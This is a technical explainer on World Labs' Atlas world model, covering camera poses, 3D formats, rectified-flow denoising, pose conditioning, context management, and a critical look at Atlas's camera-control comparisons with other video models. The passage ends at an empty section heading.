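# Atlas, World Labs' world model for camera-controlled video, 3D reconstruction and robot simulation

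## What is Atlas, and what does it build on?

Atlas is a generative AI model that produces video from a few photographs, following a camera movement the user specifies. It can also output the scene in 3D. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded with three colleagues in 2024, announced Atlas on 1 September 2026. The company calls it a world model, a term with several senses that broadly means a model that represents an environment well enough to predict how it looks or changes.

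World Labs trained Atlas from scratch to work with text, images, video and 3D data. Its launch post, *Atlas* (2026), describes uses from film-making to robotics. The model generates up to a minute of 1440p video (1,440 pixels high) from one or more images and a camera path. It can reconstruct a real place in 3D from as few as one photograph or as many as dozens. It can also reframe existing video. An editor with footage of one event from three to five phones or action cameras can freeze the action and swing the viewpoint around it, an effect that normally requires an expensive studio. For robotics, Atlas generates the colour and depth images that a simulated robot's sensors would pick up as the robot moves. It also makes still images and 360-degree panoramas from text, though World Labs does not treat image generation as the model's main purpose. Only selected partners could use Atlas at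 first. It opened to the public on 12 November, according to the list of posts in World Labs' *Research & Insights*.

### Cameras, views and 3D formats

Nearly everything Atlas does depends on camera pose, which is a camera's position and direction in 3D space. For example, a phone might be 1.5 metres above a kitchen floor, just inside the door, and pointing at the window. Turning it toward the stove changes its pose. A camera path is the sequence of poses that a video follows, such as the one a phone takes when someone films while walking from the door to the window.

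Novel view synthesis means producing an image of a scene from a viewpoint where no input photograph was taken. For example, given photographs of a kitchen taken from the door and the window, software produces the view from the top of the refrigerator. Some methods generate the new image directly from the photographs. Others first build a 3D description of the scene and then render it from the new viewpoint.

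Such descriptions come in several formats. A depth map is an image that stores the distance from the camera to the surface seen at each pixel. In the photograph from the door, a pixel on the table might hold 1.2 metres and a pixel on the far wall 4 metres. If software also knows the camera pose, it can work out where each pixel lies in the room. This produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that marks the visible surfaces. From across the room the point cloud looks like a kitchen, but up close there are visible gaps between the points.

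Gaussian splats fill those gaps with small, translucent, coloured blobs that a computer can render quickly from any viewpoint. Each blob can stretch and turn to fit the surface it covers, so a layer of flat blobs can represent a tabletop, and a few long, thin ones can represent a chair leg.

### Why a few photographs are not enough

A photograph shows the direction from the camera to each visible point, but not the distance. A toy car near the lens can cover the same pixels as a real car down the street. A second photograph from another position helps, because near things shift more than far things when the camera moves. For two identical cameras side by side, pointing the same way, the distance to a feature equals the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 10 centimetres, a feature that shifts by 50 pixels is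 2 metres away.

The same calculation is less reliable for distant features. A shift of 5 pixels puts a feature at 20 metres, but a one-pixel error changes that estimate to about 17 or 25 metres. On a blank white wall, the software may find no features to match. Geometry also can't recover the colour of a surface that no photograph shows, such as the back of a sofa.

For years the practical answer was to take more photographs. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, introduced the neural radiance field, the method that made photorealistic novel view synthesis widely known. Ben Mildenhall later co-founded World Labs. A NeRF is a small neural network that holds a single scene. Its input is five numbers, three for a location and two for a viewing direction, and its output is the density of matter at that location and the colour it sends in that direction. To render a pixel,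 the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at points along the ray, and blends the answers:

C = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ

Here C is the colour of the pixel, cᵢ the colour at the i-th point, αᵢ the opacity there, and Tᵢ the share of light that gets past all the points in front of it. The program then compares the rendered pixel with the same pixel in the photograph and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. After 100,000 to 300,000 rounds, which took one to two days on one graphics processor (GPU), the network reproduced the photographs and could render views between them.

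Mildenhall and colleagues used 20 to 62 phone photographs of each real scene, holding back an eighth of them for testing, and 100 views of each of eight computer-generated scenes. When they reduced the views of the computer-generated scenes from 100 to 25, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels for how closely a rendered image matches the true one, fell from 31.0 to 27.8.

With only a few photographs, the method can fail completely. *ViP-NeRF* (2023) explains that many different scenes then fit the photographs, and training produces one that matches those views but few others. For instance, a NeRF can place a smear of colour just in front of each camera. The smear matches that camera's photograph but looks like floating debris from anywhere else.

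Gaussian splatting made rendering far faster. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) replaced the neural network with one to five million splats per scene. The method starts from the sparse point cloud that software produces when it works out the camera poses. It puts a splat at each point, then adjusts the splats' positions, shapes, opacities and colours to match the photographs, adding and deleting splats as it goes. It blends the splats with essentially the same formula as NeRF. Training took 35 to 45 minutes, and the finished scenes rendered at 30 frames a second or more in 1080p. Mip-NeRF360, the NeRF variant with the best image quality at the time, needed 48 GPU-hours of training and 10 seconds to render each frame.

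Splats could not supply information missing from the photographs, however. Kerbl and colleagues reported artifacts wherever the photographs covered a scene poorly, and found that Mip-NeRF360 struggled there too. Other researchers added rules of thumb to the training, such as that surfaces should be smooth. *Decompositional Neural Scene Reconstruction with Generative Diffusion Prior* (2025) reports that such rules give plausible results where coverage is thin but still fail in areas no camera captured, and argues that the missing knowledge has to come from outside the photographs.

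### Borrowing knowledge from generative models

The outside source is usually a diffusion model, a model that generates data by removing noise step by step. It is trained on millions of pictures with added noise, which it learns to remove. To make a new picture of a beach, it starts from pure noise and removes it in stages until sand and water appear. A model trained this way on many pictures of rooms has, in effect, learned what the backs of sofas tend to look like.

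Wu, Mildenhall and colleagues (2023) combined such a model with a NeRF in *ReconFusion*. They trained the diffusion model to generate a likely view from a new camera pose, given a few photographs and their poses. They then trained the NeRF to match the real photographs, as before, and to look plausible from random new poses. For the second goal, the program rendered the NeRF from a random pose at each step, added noise to the image, used the diffusion model to turn it into a plausible picture, and adjusted the NeRF to match that picture more closely. The weight of this goal fell from 1 to 0.1 over the training. In tests with three, six and nine photographs, *ReconFusion* improved on earlier methods for reconstruction from few views.

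They kept the NeRF because the diffusion model's pictures, though plausible individually, often disagreed with each other when the pose or the random starting noise changed. A window might have four panes when seen from the left and six from the right. The NeRF forced the content of these pictures into a single shape.

Another way to get agreement is to condition each new part of the output on the input and on what the model has already generated. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work this way. They are autoregressive, meaning that they generate a sequence one element at a time, each conditioned on the elements before it, so the tenth word of a reply depends on the first nine. Most of them are transformers, neural networks in which one part of a sequence can draw directly on other parts, however far back. When a transformer processes "it" in a sentence, it can draw on the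 word "cup" twenty words earlier. In a video model of the same design, a patch of frame 40 that shows a red door can draw on the patch of frame 3 that showed the same door, so the door is likely to stay red, though the design doesn't guarantee it. Atlas is a model of this kind, which World Labs describes as an autoregressive diffusion transformer.

### World Labs before Atlas

The founders of World Labs had worked on most of these pieces. Li became known for ImageNet, the image collection that helped computers recognise objects reliably, according to The Star's *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024). She and Mildenhall founded the company with Justin Johnson, her former student, and Christoph Lassner. Johnson had co-written SynSin, a 2020 system for novel view synthesis from a single image. Lassner had built Pulsar, a fast renderer for scenes made of spheres,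 which Kerbl and colleagues credit as an inspiration for their own renderer.

Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, says World Labs was founded in January 2024. The company announced its plans that September, having raised $230 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Radical Ventures. It was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*. In February 2026 World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion from a group that included NVIDIA, Autodesk and the chip maker AMD. It agreed to join AMD seven months later.

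The company showed its first explorable 3D scenes in December 2024. In autumn 2025 it then released two systems that took nearly opposite routes.

World Labs released RTFM, short for Real-Time Frame Model, as a research preview on 16 October 2025. It takes one or more images of a scene and generates further frames as the user moves around, without using a point cloud, splats or any other explicit 3D representation. World Labs calls it a learned renderer because it learns to reproduce reflections and shadows from video, whereas ordinary graphics software uses hand-written rules (*RTFM*, 2025). Memory is the weak point of such systems, because each new frame adds to the number the model must consult. RTFM gives every frame a camera pose and retrieves only nearby frames when it generates a new view. This let it run at interactive speed on a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU while still remembering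 places the user had left. But its scenes were static, and it produced only images, which a game engine or physics simulator cannot use as geometry.

Marble, which World Labs opened to everyone on 12 November 2025, produces the geometry. It builds a persistent 3D world from text, images, video or a rough layout of boxes and planes, and users can edit the world, enlarge it and join it to others. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) lists the export formats as Gaussian splats, video and triangle meshes, which are surfaces made of small flat triangles and the format most 3D software expects. SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasted Marble, whose users could download a world as a 3D model, with RTFM, which generated its views on the fly. The World API, released on 21 January 2026, lets other companies' software send text, photographs, a panorama or a video and automatically get back a Marble world that people can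 walk through on screen. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) lists uses including virtual film sets, architectural sketches and test environments for robots.

Atlas combines the two routes in one model. Like RTFM, it can generate frames directly from earlier frames and their camera poses, but it also handles depth maps. According to Rubloff's *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, this is the change that lets it output point clouds as well as splats, the format Marble uses. A user with three photographs of a cottage can therefore ask for a video that flies over the roof, or for a 3D reconstruction of the cottage to load into other software. Atlas also accepts video of moving scenes, which World Labs had left as a future extension when it released RTFM.

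Every view of a static splat scene shows the same cottage, including any mistake in it, because the splats stay fixed. Directly generated frames are only as consistent as the model can make them, but they aren't limited by a fixed 3D format. Johnson stressed on Hacker News (2026), a discussion site, that many of the results in the launch post are frames of this kind, made without explicit 3D, which is optional. On the day of the launch he also discussed the two approaches in a podcast, TWIML AI's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026), and explained why the field still has no established recipe for building world models.

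## How does Atlas turn photographs and a camera path into video?

Atlas generates a video one frame at a time. Suppose a user has two photographs of a kitchen, one from the door and one from the window, and wants a video in which the camera moves from one spot to the other. Each photograph first gets a camera pose. An encoder then compresses the photographs, and each is placed at a position in 3D space within the spatial context, World Labs' term for the inputs Atlas conditions on. The user supplies the pose of the first frame. Atlas starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture of the kitchen from that pose remains. The finished frame joins the context, and the process repeats with the next pose until the path ends.

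World Labs calls this design a multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer in its launch post. Multimodal means Atlas handles several kinds of data directly, currently text, images, camera poses and depth maps. It treats a video as a sequence of images. Each image and depth map has its own camera pose.

Because Atlas is autoregressive, each task is a sequence in which the inputs come before the outputs. For the kitchen video, the sequence might start with two photographs, each with its pose, followed by a new pose and its frame, then another new pose and its frame. For an image made from text, the sequence is a description followed by an image.

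Atlas generates each element by diffusion, which works well for data that vary continuously, such as colours and distances. A language model instead picks its next word from a fixed vocabulary. Atlas combines diffusion and autoregression in one model, though developers often keep them separate. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) presents NVIDIA's family of world models, which has diffusion models for continuous data and separate autoregressive models for discrete tokens.

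The transformer is the neural network itself. It spends most of its time multiplying large matrices, which GPUs do quickly.

Many video generators instead produce a whole window of frames together, and each frame can draw on later frames as well as earlier ones. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *InSpatio-WorldFM* that this makes interaction slow, because each step has to process every frame in the window. They also warn that small spatial errors can build up over a long video until the shape of the scene drifts. Generating single frames avoids the wait, but errors can still build up. If Atlas draws a cupboard slightly too wide in one frame, the mistake can carry over, because that frame becomes part of the context for the next. The original photographs can stay in the context too, which should limit drift in the parts of the scene they show.

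### Giving each photograph a pose

A camera's pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. For the photograph from the kitchen door, the position might be (0, 0, 1.5), meaning 1.5 metres above a chosen point on the floor. The width of the camera's view matters too, because a zoomed-in photograph from the door can look like an ordinary one from the middle of the room. Shen and colleagues therefore give their model two matrices for each image, one for position and rotation and one for lens properties such as focal length.

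Software doesn't need to estimate the camera's position for a single photograph, because that camera can serve as the origin from which everything else is measured. With several photographs of one place, it has to work out where each camera stood relative to the others, which it does by finding features that appear in more than one photograph.

This limits which photographs will work. When a Hacker News user asked whether Atlas could generate 3D from images without pose information, Justin Johnson, posting as jcjohns, answered that it could if the images were "poseable". Photographs of the same space need some overlap, with the same object or part of the scene visible in several views. In the kitchen, the photograph from the door might show the refrigerator and the table, and the one from the window might show the table and the stove, so the table links them. A close-up of the inside of the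 pantry would have no such link unless the user added a photograph showing the pantry and the table together.

Users can also position images by hand, including images of different places. In one demonstration, World Labs put two unrelated pictures side by side in the context, and Atlas generated a world that joined them with doorways, hallways and nooks. The positions also determine how much space Atlas has to fill. If a library and a greenhouse are three metres apart, there is room for little more than a doorway, but at 20 metres there is room for a long corridor.

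### Compressing the images

A standard widescreen 1440p frame is 2,560 pixels wide and 1,440 high, with three colour values per pixel, or about 11 million numbers in all. Denoising all of them repeatedly would be slow, and much of the computation would go into detail that hardly matters, such as the exact grain of a plaster wall.

Atlas is a latent diffusion model, so it adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image, called the latent. Such models usually compress images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns that grid back into an image as close as possible to the original. For example, an encoder might shrink each side of a 2560 by 1440 frame by a factor of eight and store 16 numbers at each position. The latent would then have 320 by 180 positions and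 hold about 920,000 numbers, a twelfth as many as the original frame. World Labs has not published the compression Atlas uses.

The transformer divides the latent into patches and processes each one as a token. After denoising, the decoder produces the full-size frame. The decoder can only approximate detail that compression leaves out of the latent, so small lettering on a spice jar may come out wrong even if the diffusion model has placed the jar correctly.

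### Turning noise into a frame

World Labs describes Atlas as a rectified flow model, a type of diffusion model that learns to move from noise to data along straight lines. The company gives no equations, but the standard form is short. Let x₀ be random noise and x₁ the latent of a real image. During training, the program picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real image. (Some papers number the times the other way round.) As t increases, the mixture moves in a straight line at a constant velocity, x₁ − x₀. The network receives the mixture, the time and the context C, which for Atlas includes the photographs and poses. Its output is an estimate of the velocity, v(xₜ, t, C), and training reduces the squared error:

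‖v(xₜ, t, C) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

For example, one number in a latent might describe the brightness of a cupboard door. Its true value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network estimates 1.0, the squared error is 0.04, and the program adjusts the network to reduce that error.

To generate a new frame, the program starts with noise and repeatedly moves a small distance Δ in the direction the network gives:

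xₜ₊Δ = xₜ + Δ · v(xₜ, t, C)

With four steps of 0.25 and a correct velocity of 1.2, the number rises by 0.3 at each step, from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In this example, a single step of length 1 would have reached the same value.

More steps become necessary when the context leaves several answers open. Suppose the number describes a curtain that no photograph shows, which is equally likely to be bright (0.8) or dark (−0.8). The squared error is smallest when the network gives the average of the velocities that are still possible. From a starting noise of 0.4, the average destination is 0, so the first velocity is −0.4. One full step would end at 0, a grey curtain that is neither bright nor dark. Four steps give a different result, assuming normally distributed noise and a perfectly trained network:

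| Time t | Value before the step | Velocity | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.14 | 0.79 |

For the first two steps, the number drifts toward grey. But as the noise shrinks, a value above zero becomes better evidence for the bright curtain, and the last step brings the number almost exactly to the bright curtain's value. Starting from −0.4 would have led to the dark curtain. In a real frame, hundreds of thousands of such numbers change together, so all the patches of the curtain can settle on the same colour.

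This is why World Labs can trade speed against quality by changing the number of denoising steps. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a fast version of their model through distillation, in which a fast model learns to match the results of a slower one. A single step recovered the coarse geometry but rendered fine texture poorly, and two steps gave visibly sharper detail. The second step helped only if the first had removed most of the noise, because otherwise its task was nearly the same as that of a one-step model.

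World Labs names distillation, classifier-free guidance and a shifted noise schedule among the techniques available to Atlas. The last two affect how the denoising works. Classifier-free guidance makes the output follow its instructions more closely. The program calculates one velocity with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. If the velocities are 0.5 and 0.2, and the program doubles the difference, it uses 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8. A shifted noise schedule devotes more of the work to the noisiest stages, where the layout of the picture takes shape. Shen and colleagues weighted their training toward those stages so that their model would learn stable geometry before texture.

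### How a network can use a camera pose

The denoising network also needs the new camera's position and direction. World Labs says that Atlas conditions each image on an explicit pose, but it has not said how Atlas feeds the pose to the network. Shen and colleagues published a comparison of three ways to do this for *InSpatio-WorldFM*, an open-source model they built partly because World Labs had released so few details of RTFM.

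The simplest method is to pass the camera's position and rotation through a small neural network and add the result to every patch. Every patch then receives the same information, so the main network has to learn that a patch at the left edge of the frame has a different viewing direction from one at the right edge.

Plücker ray coordinates supply that direction. For each patch, the program takes the ray that runs from the camera through the patch's centre and describes it with six numbers, (o × d, d), where o is the camera's position, d is the ray's direction and × is the cross product. In the kitchen, the first axis points to the window, the second to the left and the third up. For the phone at (0, 0, 1.5), a patch whose ray points straight at the window has d = (1, 0, 0), and its six numbers are (0, 1.5, 0, 1, 0, 0). If the phone moves two metres toward the window, the numbers stay the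 same because the ray still lies on the same line through the room. If the phone instead moves one metre to the left, the third number changes from 0 to −1. Patches in different photographs whose rays run along the same line therefore get the same six numbers, which helps the network match them.

Projective positional encoding, or PRoPE, builds the cameras into attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on other parts of a sequence. Each patch of the new frame has a vector called a query, and each patch it can draw on has a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more of that patch's value the new patch takes in. PRoPE multiplies the query by a matrix for the new camera, and the key and value by a matrix for the camera that took the other image. If P₁ and P₂ are the projection matrices of the two cameras, the match between query q and key k becomes:

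(P₁ᵀ q) · (P₂⁻¹ k) = qᵀ P₁ P₂⁻¹ k

The product P₁P₂⁻¹ describes how one camera sits relative to the other. Moving the origin from the kitchen door to the garden gate would change both matrices but not the product, so the network doesn't have to learn that the choice of origin is irrelevant.

Shen and colleagues chose PRoPE because it learned fastest and gave the most stable camera control of the methods they compared. They ran the comparison on a model built on one small image generator, so it doesn't show which method would work best in a model as large as Atlas.

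Their model also receives a point cloud rendered from the target pose, which roughly shows what the new camera should see. This rendering provides so much guidance that, early in training, the network relied on it and made little use of the reference photograph. They therefore trained with the photograph alone at first, then phased in the point cloud and sometimes masked it. World Labs gave RTFM much weaker guidance in the form of each frame's pose, which conveys only that the scene occupies ordinary 3D space.

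Whichever method a developer uses, the network must learn from examples how a camera's pose affects the picture. Shen and colleagues took 16 frames from each real video clip and used reconstruction software to estimate their poses and depth maps. Four frames served as references, and the network learned to generate the other 12 from their poses. Errors in the estimates made the model's camera movements less stable. Brief further training on scenes from Unreal Engine, a game engine that supplies exact poses, significantly improved those movements.

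### Poses, words and key presses

Most video models take camera instructions as text. A user might write "truck left, then crane up", which means moving the camera left and then raising it. This doesn't specify how far the camera travels, how fast it moves or where it points at the end. The camera might move half a metre in one generated video and cross the whole room in another. Users who want a particular shot have to reword the prompt and try again.

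A camera path removes that ambiguity from the instruction. If the camera moves two metres to the left in four seconds at 24 frames a second, the path has 96 frames, and each pose is about two centimetres from the previous one. Users don't need to type every pose, because software can calculate the poses between a few key cameras. An illustration in World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) shows a user placing four key cameras in a living room and dragging them to adjust the shot.

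Other interactive models, such as Google's world model Genie 3, take key presses as input. Johnson said Genie 3 has to learn how key presses relate to changes in the world, and that its users have no clear way to shape that world beyond the first image and a text prompt. With Atlas, users can put a picture at a chosen spot and steer the camera toward it. Johnson was describing a competitor's product, but the inputs do differ, because a camera pose specifies an exact destination and pressing "forward" for two seconds does not.

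World Labs advertises "pixel-perfect" camera control, but a network that has learned from examples can still put an object a few pixels off, even when the camera path is specified exactly.

### Saving work and choosing what to keep

When Atlas generates a frame, every patch of that frame can draw on the keys and values of the images in the context. These need not change during the steps that turn noise into the new frame, so the program can calculate them once and store them. Companies that run language models rely on this technique, called KV-caching. With seven photographs in the context and 20 denoising steps, a program without a cache would process each photograph 20 times to make one frame, or 140 times in total. With a cache, it processes each photograph once, and for the next frame it only has to add the frame it just finished.

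World Labs calls RTFM's cache an implicit representation of the world. The network can use the cache to render the room from a new pose, even though it stores no list of walls and tables. Atlas can use the same technique.

Even with the cache, a longer context takes more computation, because each new patch has to compare its query with every stored key. When World Labs released RTFM, it said that with standard video architectures, interactive 4K video at 60 frames a second would require over 100,000 tokens a second, and remembering an hour or more of it would take a context of well over 100 million tokens. The per-second figure works out to about 1,700 tokens a frame. A 1440p frame has 44% as many pixels, so at the same rate it would need about 740 tokens, and a minute of 1440p video at 24 frames a second would need roughly a million. These figures are rough because World Labs has not published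 how many tokens Atlas uses.

RTFM reduces the load by retrieving only frames near the target pose, a technique World Labs calls context juggling. While the camera is at the stove, the context holds views of the stove and the counter. When the camera moves into the hall, views of the hall replace them, and the earlier views return when the camera comes back. If each context held 30 frames at 740 tokens each, the network would process about 22,000 tokens, however long the user had been exploring.

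The technique carries over to Atlas. Atlas's project lead, who posts on Hacker News as keunhong and is apparently the researcher Keunhong Park, wrote there that context length limits Atlas much as it limits language models and other video models, but that users can manage the context creatively because it can be any sequence of images with poses. The project lead was replying to someone who asked what it would take to combine every photograph ever taken into a 3D model of the whole world, and thought clever context management could potentially do it. Nobody has shown anything close to that, though World Labs says Atlas can use over a hundred input images in one context.

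Choosing frames well is hard because the nearest camera may not have a useful view. It may be on the other side of a wall, and a useful view of a distant tower may come from across the square. If the program leaves out the only frame that shows the back of a cupboard, Atlas has to generate that side again, and the new version may not match the old one. World Labs has described retrieving frames by nearness but hasn't given the exact rule.

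Frames can also enter the context in a different order from the one a viewer will see. For some scenes in the Frameboy demo, which runs a faster variant of Atlas, World Labs started from one image, had Atlas generate views from several other positions, and added these to the context before anyone explored the scene. These first views establish what the place looks like, and later frames mostly fill in between them.

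### The one-minute video

The longest example in the launch post is a one-minute video at 1440p. In the post, World Labs says only that it used a few reference images and a hand-designed camera path. On Hacker News, Johnson explained that the team placed seven unrelated images in space and prompted Atlas to interpolate between them along that path. World Labs' *Introducing Atlas* (2026), a thread on X, also gives the number of images as seven.

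World Labs has not published the positions or the path. If the video starts at the first image and ends at the seventh, with equal time between neighbours, the camera crosses six gaps of ten seconds each. At 24 frames a second, each gap takes 240 frames and the whole video 1,440. Seven of those frames could match the supplied images, and Atlas would have to generate the other 1,433.

The images constrain some of those frames more than others. Half a second after leaving the first image, the camera still sees most of what that image shows, so Atlas mainly has to shift near things more than far things and fill in a strip at the edge. Five seconds in, the camera may see nothing from either neighbouring image. If one shows a forest and the next a city street, Atlas has to generate a place that could plausibly lie between them. In the last seconds of the gap it has less freedom again, because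 the generated surroundings have to line up with the second image when the camera arrives.

Context juggling suits such a path. While the camera moves from the third image to the fourth, those two images and the most recent frames are the most useful context, and the first image can be dropped. World Labs says that long videos combine moving the camera with managing the spatial context, but it has not described how it did this for the one-minute example. Johnson pointed out that the waves move slightly near the end of that video.

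The team's choices therefore shape much of the result. Moving the fourth image farther away gives Atlas more space to fill, while adding an eighth in the middle of a gap leaves it less to invent. The team can also film the same world along a different camera path, provided that the frames Atlas has already generated stay in its context. Without those frames, Atlas could fill the same gap with a bridge in the first video and a tunnel in the second.

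## Does Atlas follow a camera path better than other video models?

World Labs asked raters from outside the company to compare Atlas with five other video models. Each trial began with one image and a sequence of one to three film-making camera movements, such as a pan (turning the camera sideways on the spot), a truck (moving it sideways) or a crane (moving it up or down). Atlas and one rival each made a video, and the raters judged which followed the intended path better. SiliconANGLE describes the evaluation as blind, meaning the raters did not know which model had made each video.

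Most votes went to Atlas in every pairing:

| Rival | Share of votes for Atlas |
|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 75% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 81% |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 86% |
| FLUX 3 | 93% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 94% |

World Labs says the lead grows as the paths become more complex, but it has not published separate results for one, two and three movements.

### Camera poses against text prompts

Atlas received the exact camera poses, while the other models received a text description of the path in standard film terms. These terms don't specify how far the camera should move, so a model could follow the description and still lose the vote.

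World Labs says that the rival models do not accept camera poses directly, and that text is the most common way to describe camera movements. It concedes that better prompts, including prompts that combine text with other media, might help some of them. For example, a video can show a model the camera path to follow. *Beyond Inpainting* (2026, appendix), a paper on camera-controlled video, tested a model called CamCloneMaster by giving it a synthetic video whose camera followed the target path.

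Academic comparisons can have the same imbalance. On the WorldScore benchmark, *ENGRAM* (2026) gave camera instructions to general video models as text prompts and to camera-controlled systems as numeric poses.

The comparison is reasonable for someone choosing a product, such as a director who wants to know which tool will deliver a planned shot, because each tool received its normal kind of input. The result favours Atlas. But only Atlas received the distances, speeds and angles of the path, so the votes can't show whether it would beat another model that had the same information.

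### How much the votes can show

World Labs has not said how many raters, clips or votes the test involved. This matters because a share based on few votes is imprecise. If a share p comes from n independent votes, its 95% interval is roughly:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If Atlas's 75% against MiniMax H3 came from 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval would be about 66% to 84%. With 400 votes, it would be about 71% to 79%. With 100 votes per rival, the interval against Gemini Omni Flash would be about 73% to 89%, which overlaps the MiniMax H3 interval too much to establish which rival came closer to Atlas.

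Votes on the same clip aren't independent. If MiniMax H3 pans the wrong way in one video, all the raters who see it are likely to choose Atlas. If five raters judge each of 20 clips and always agree, their 100 votes provide only as much information as 20 independent votes, and the interval widens to about 56% to 94%. Raters usually agree only partly. With m votes per clip and a correlation of ρ between votes on the same clip, n votes are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent votes. For example, with ten votes on each of 40 clips and a correlation of 0.3, the 400 votes are equivalent to about 108 independent ones.

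The larger leads are hard to explain by chance, even in a small test. If raters had no preference, Atlas would get 19 or more of 20 independent votes in about one of every 50,000 tests, and 15 or more in about one of every 48.

A vote also doesn't measure how closely the winning video followed the camera path. A rater can see that the camera went right instead of left, but would struggle to notice that it turned 27 degrees instead of 30.

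The raters also didn't judge image quality or realism, so a video could win by following the camera path perfectly even if the objects in it looked distorted. *WanderBench* (2026), which tests how models explore a scene from an input video, found that visual quality and camera control tended to trade off across eight models. The model with the best camera control had the lowest visual quality. Ranking models by quality alone therefore favours those that move the camera less.

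### Measuring the error in a camera path

Researchers can measure camera control without human raters. They run pose-estimation software on the generated video to recover the path its camera appears to follow, then compare that path with the one they requested.

For rotation, they calculate the angle between the requested and recovered directions in each frame. If R and R̂ are the two rotation matrices, the angle is:

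θ = arccos((trace(RᵀR̂) − 1) / 2)

A camera that should have turned 30 degrees by a certain frame but turned only 27 has an error of 3 degrees there.

Position is harder, because a video alone doesn't reveal its scale. A two-metre movement through a kitchen can look identical to a 20-centimetre movement through a doll's house. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Orbia*, a benchmark for 3D consistency, therefore multiply the recovered positions p̂ₜ by a single number s, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the requested positions pₜ. They then average the remaining distances over the N frames and divide by the length of the path, L:

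E = (1 / NL) Σₜ ‖s p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

If the path is four metres long and the camera is off by 20 centimetres on average, the error is 0.05. The formula measures errors in the path's shape but not in its overall length. A camera that moves in a straight line for one metre instead of two therefore gets an error of zero if its timing is right, because s = 2 corrects the whole path.

Camera errors from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers calculate them differently. If the camera angle is off by 3 degrees in each of 100 frames, the average error is 3 degrees. *Beyond Inpainting* would report 5.2, because it adds up the errors of all the frames in radians, and *GameWeaver* (2026) would report 9, because it squares the angles. *Momentum* (2026) splits each video into 32-frame chunks and measures errors relative to the first frame of each chunk, so a slow drift over a minute would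 barely show.

The software that recovers the path makes mistakes as well. *A Straight Line Is Not a Camera Pose* (2026) checked tests of such software by adding a straight-line path generated without any image data. On one dataset, the line had an error of 0.155 and published methods had errors between 0.039 and 0.084, so even the best method had about a quarter of the line's error. To reduce the effect of such mistakes, *Momentum* also runs the software on the reference video, even though a simulator could supply the exact poses.

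### How models with camera input perform

Several models that accept a camera path directly would be closer competitors for Atlas. Stable Virtual Camera (SEVA) generates new views from images and camera poses. Meta and the University of Oxford presented another, the Autoregressive View Model (AVM), on 18 November 2026. Like Atlas, it can take a single image or many, and it retrieves earlier views by camera pose. *Autoregressive View Model* (Zhou, Rota Bulo et al., 2026) compares AVM with six other models, starting each video from one image. The table shows rotation errors on DL3DV, a collection of videos of real places, and on the static scenes of WorldScore.

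| Model | Error on DL3DV | Error on WorldScore |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.56° | 1.66° |
| AVM | 0.65° | 1.71° |
| Gen3R | 3.25° | not available |
| LingBot-World | 8.17° | 36.23° |
| GEN3C | 8.22° | 1.55° |
| DreamX-World | 8.83° | 23.97° |
| HY-WorldPlay 1.5 | 19.23° | 18.71° |

In a 1440p frame that covers 60 degrees from left to right, a camera rotation error of 0.56 degrees shifts the centre of the picture by about 22 pixels. "Pixel-perfect" control, with a shift of no more than one pixel, would require an error below 0.03 degrees.

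The results depend heavily on the paths and scenes. GEN3C had the lowest error on WorldScore but ranked fifth on DL3DV. In a separate test, *WorldCrafter* (2026) reports average rotation errors of 54.1 for DreamX-World, 16.1 for NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0 and 13.5 for its own model, each calculated over 725 generated videos.

Lu and colleagues tested 27 models, including two of the rivals from World Labs' test but not Atlas. Nineteen were world models, most of which received camera poses, while three received movement commands. The other eight received an image and text. The researchers tried to give these eight a fair chance by turning each path into a timed script. One script called for moving right for 7.5 seconds, then left for another 7.5. Scripts also included turning angles when the camera had to rotate.

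The text models still averaged only 32.5 out of 100 for control, meaning how well they moved the camera as requested, while the world models averaged 57.3. The text models scored higher for visual quality and for whether their views fit together as one 3D scene.

The gap between the world models and the text models was widest on complicated paths. When the camera moved forward and then back, the world models averaged 62.4 and the text models 44.1. When the camera circled an object while facing it, the averages were 53.2 and 13.0. Atlas's lead may therefore also grow as paths get more complicated, though some of that growth may come from complicated paths being hard to describe in words.

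Seedance 2.5 scored 43.2 for control and MiniMax H3 scored 32.5, the reverse of their order in World Labs' test. The two tests used different paths, prompts and ways of judging, so the ranking of text models may depend on these choices.

### MiniMax H3 with a camera input

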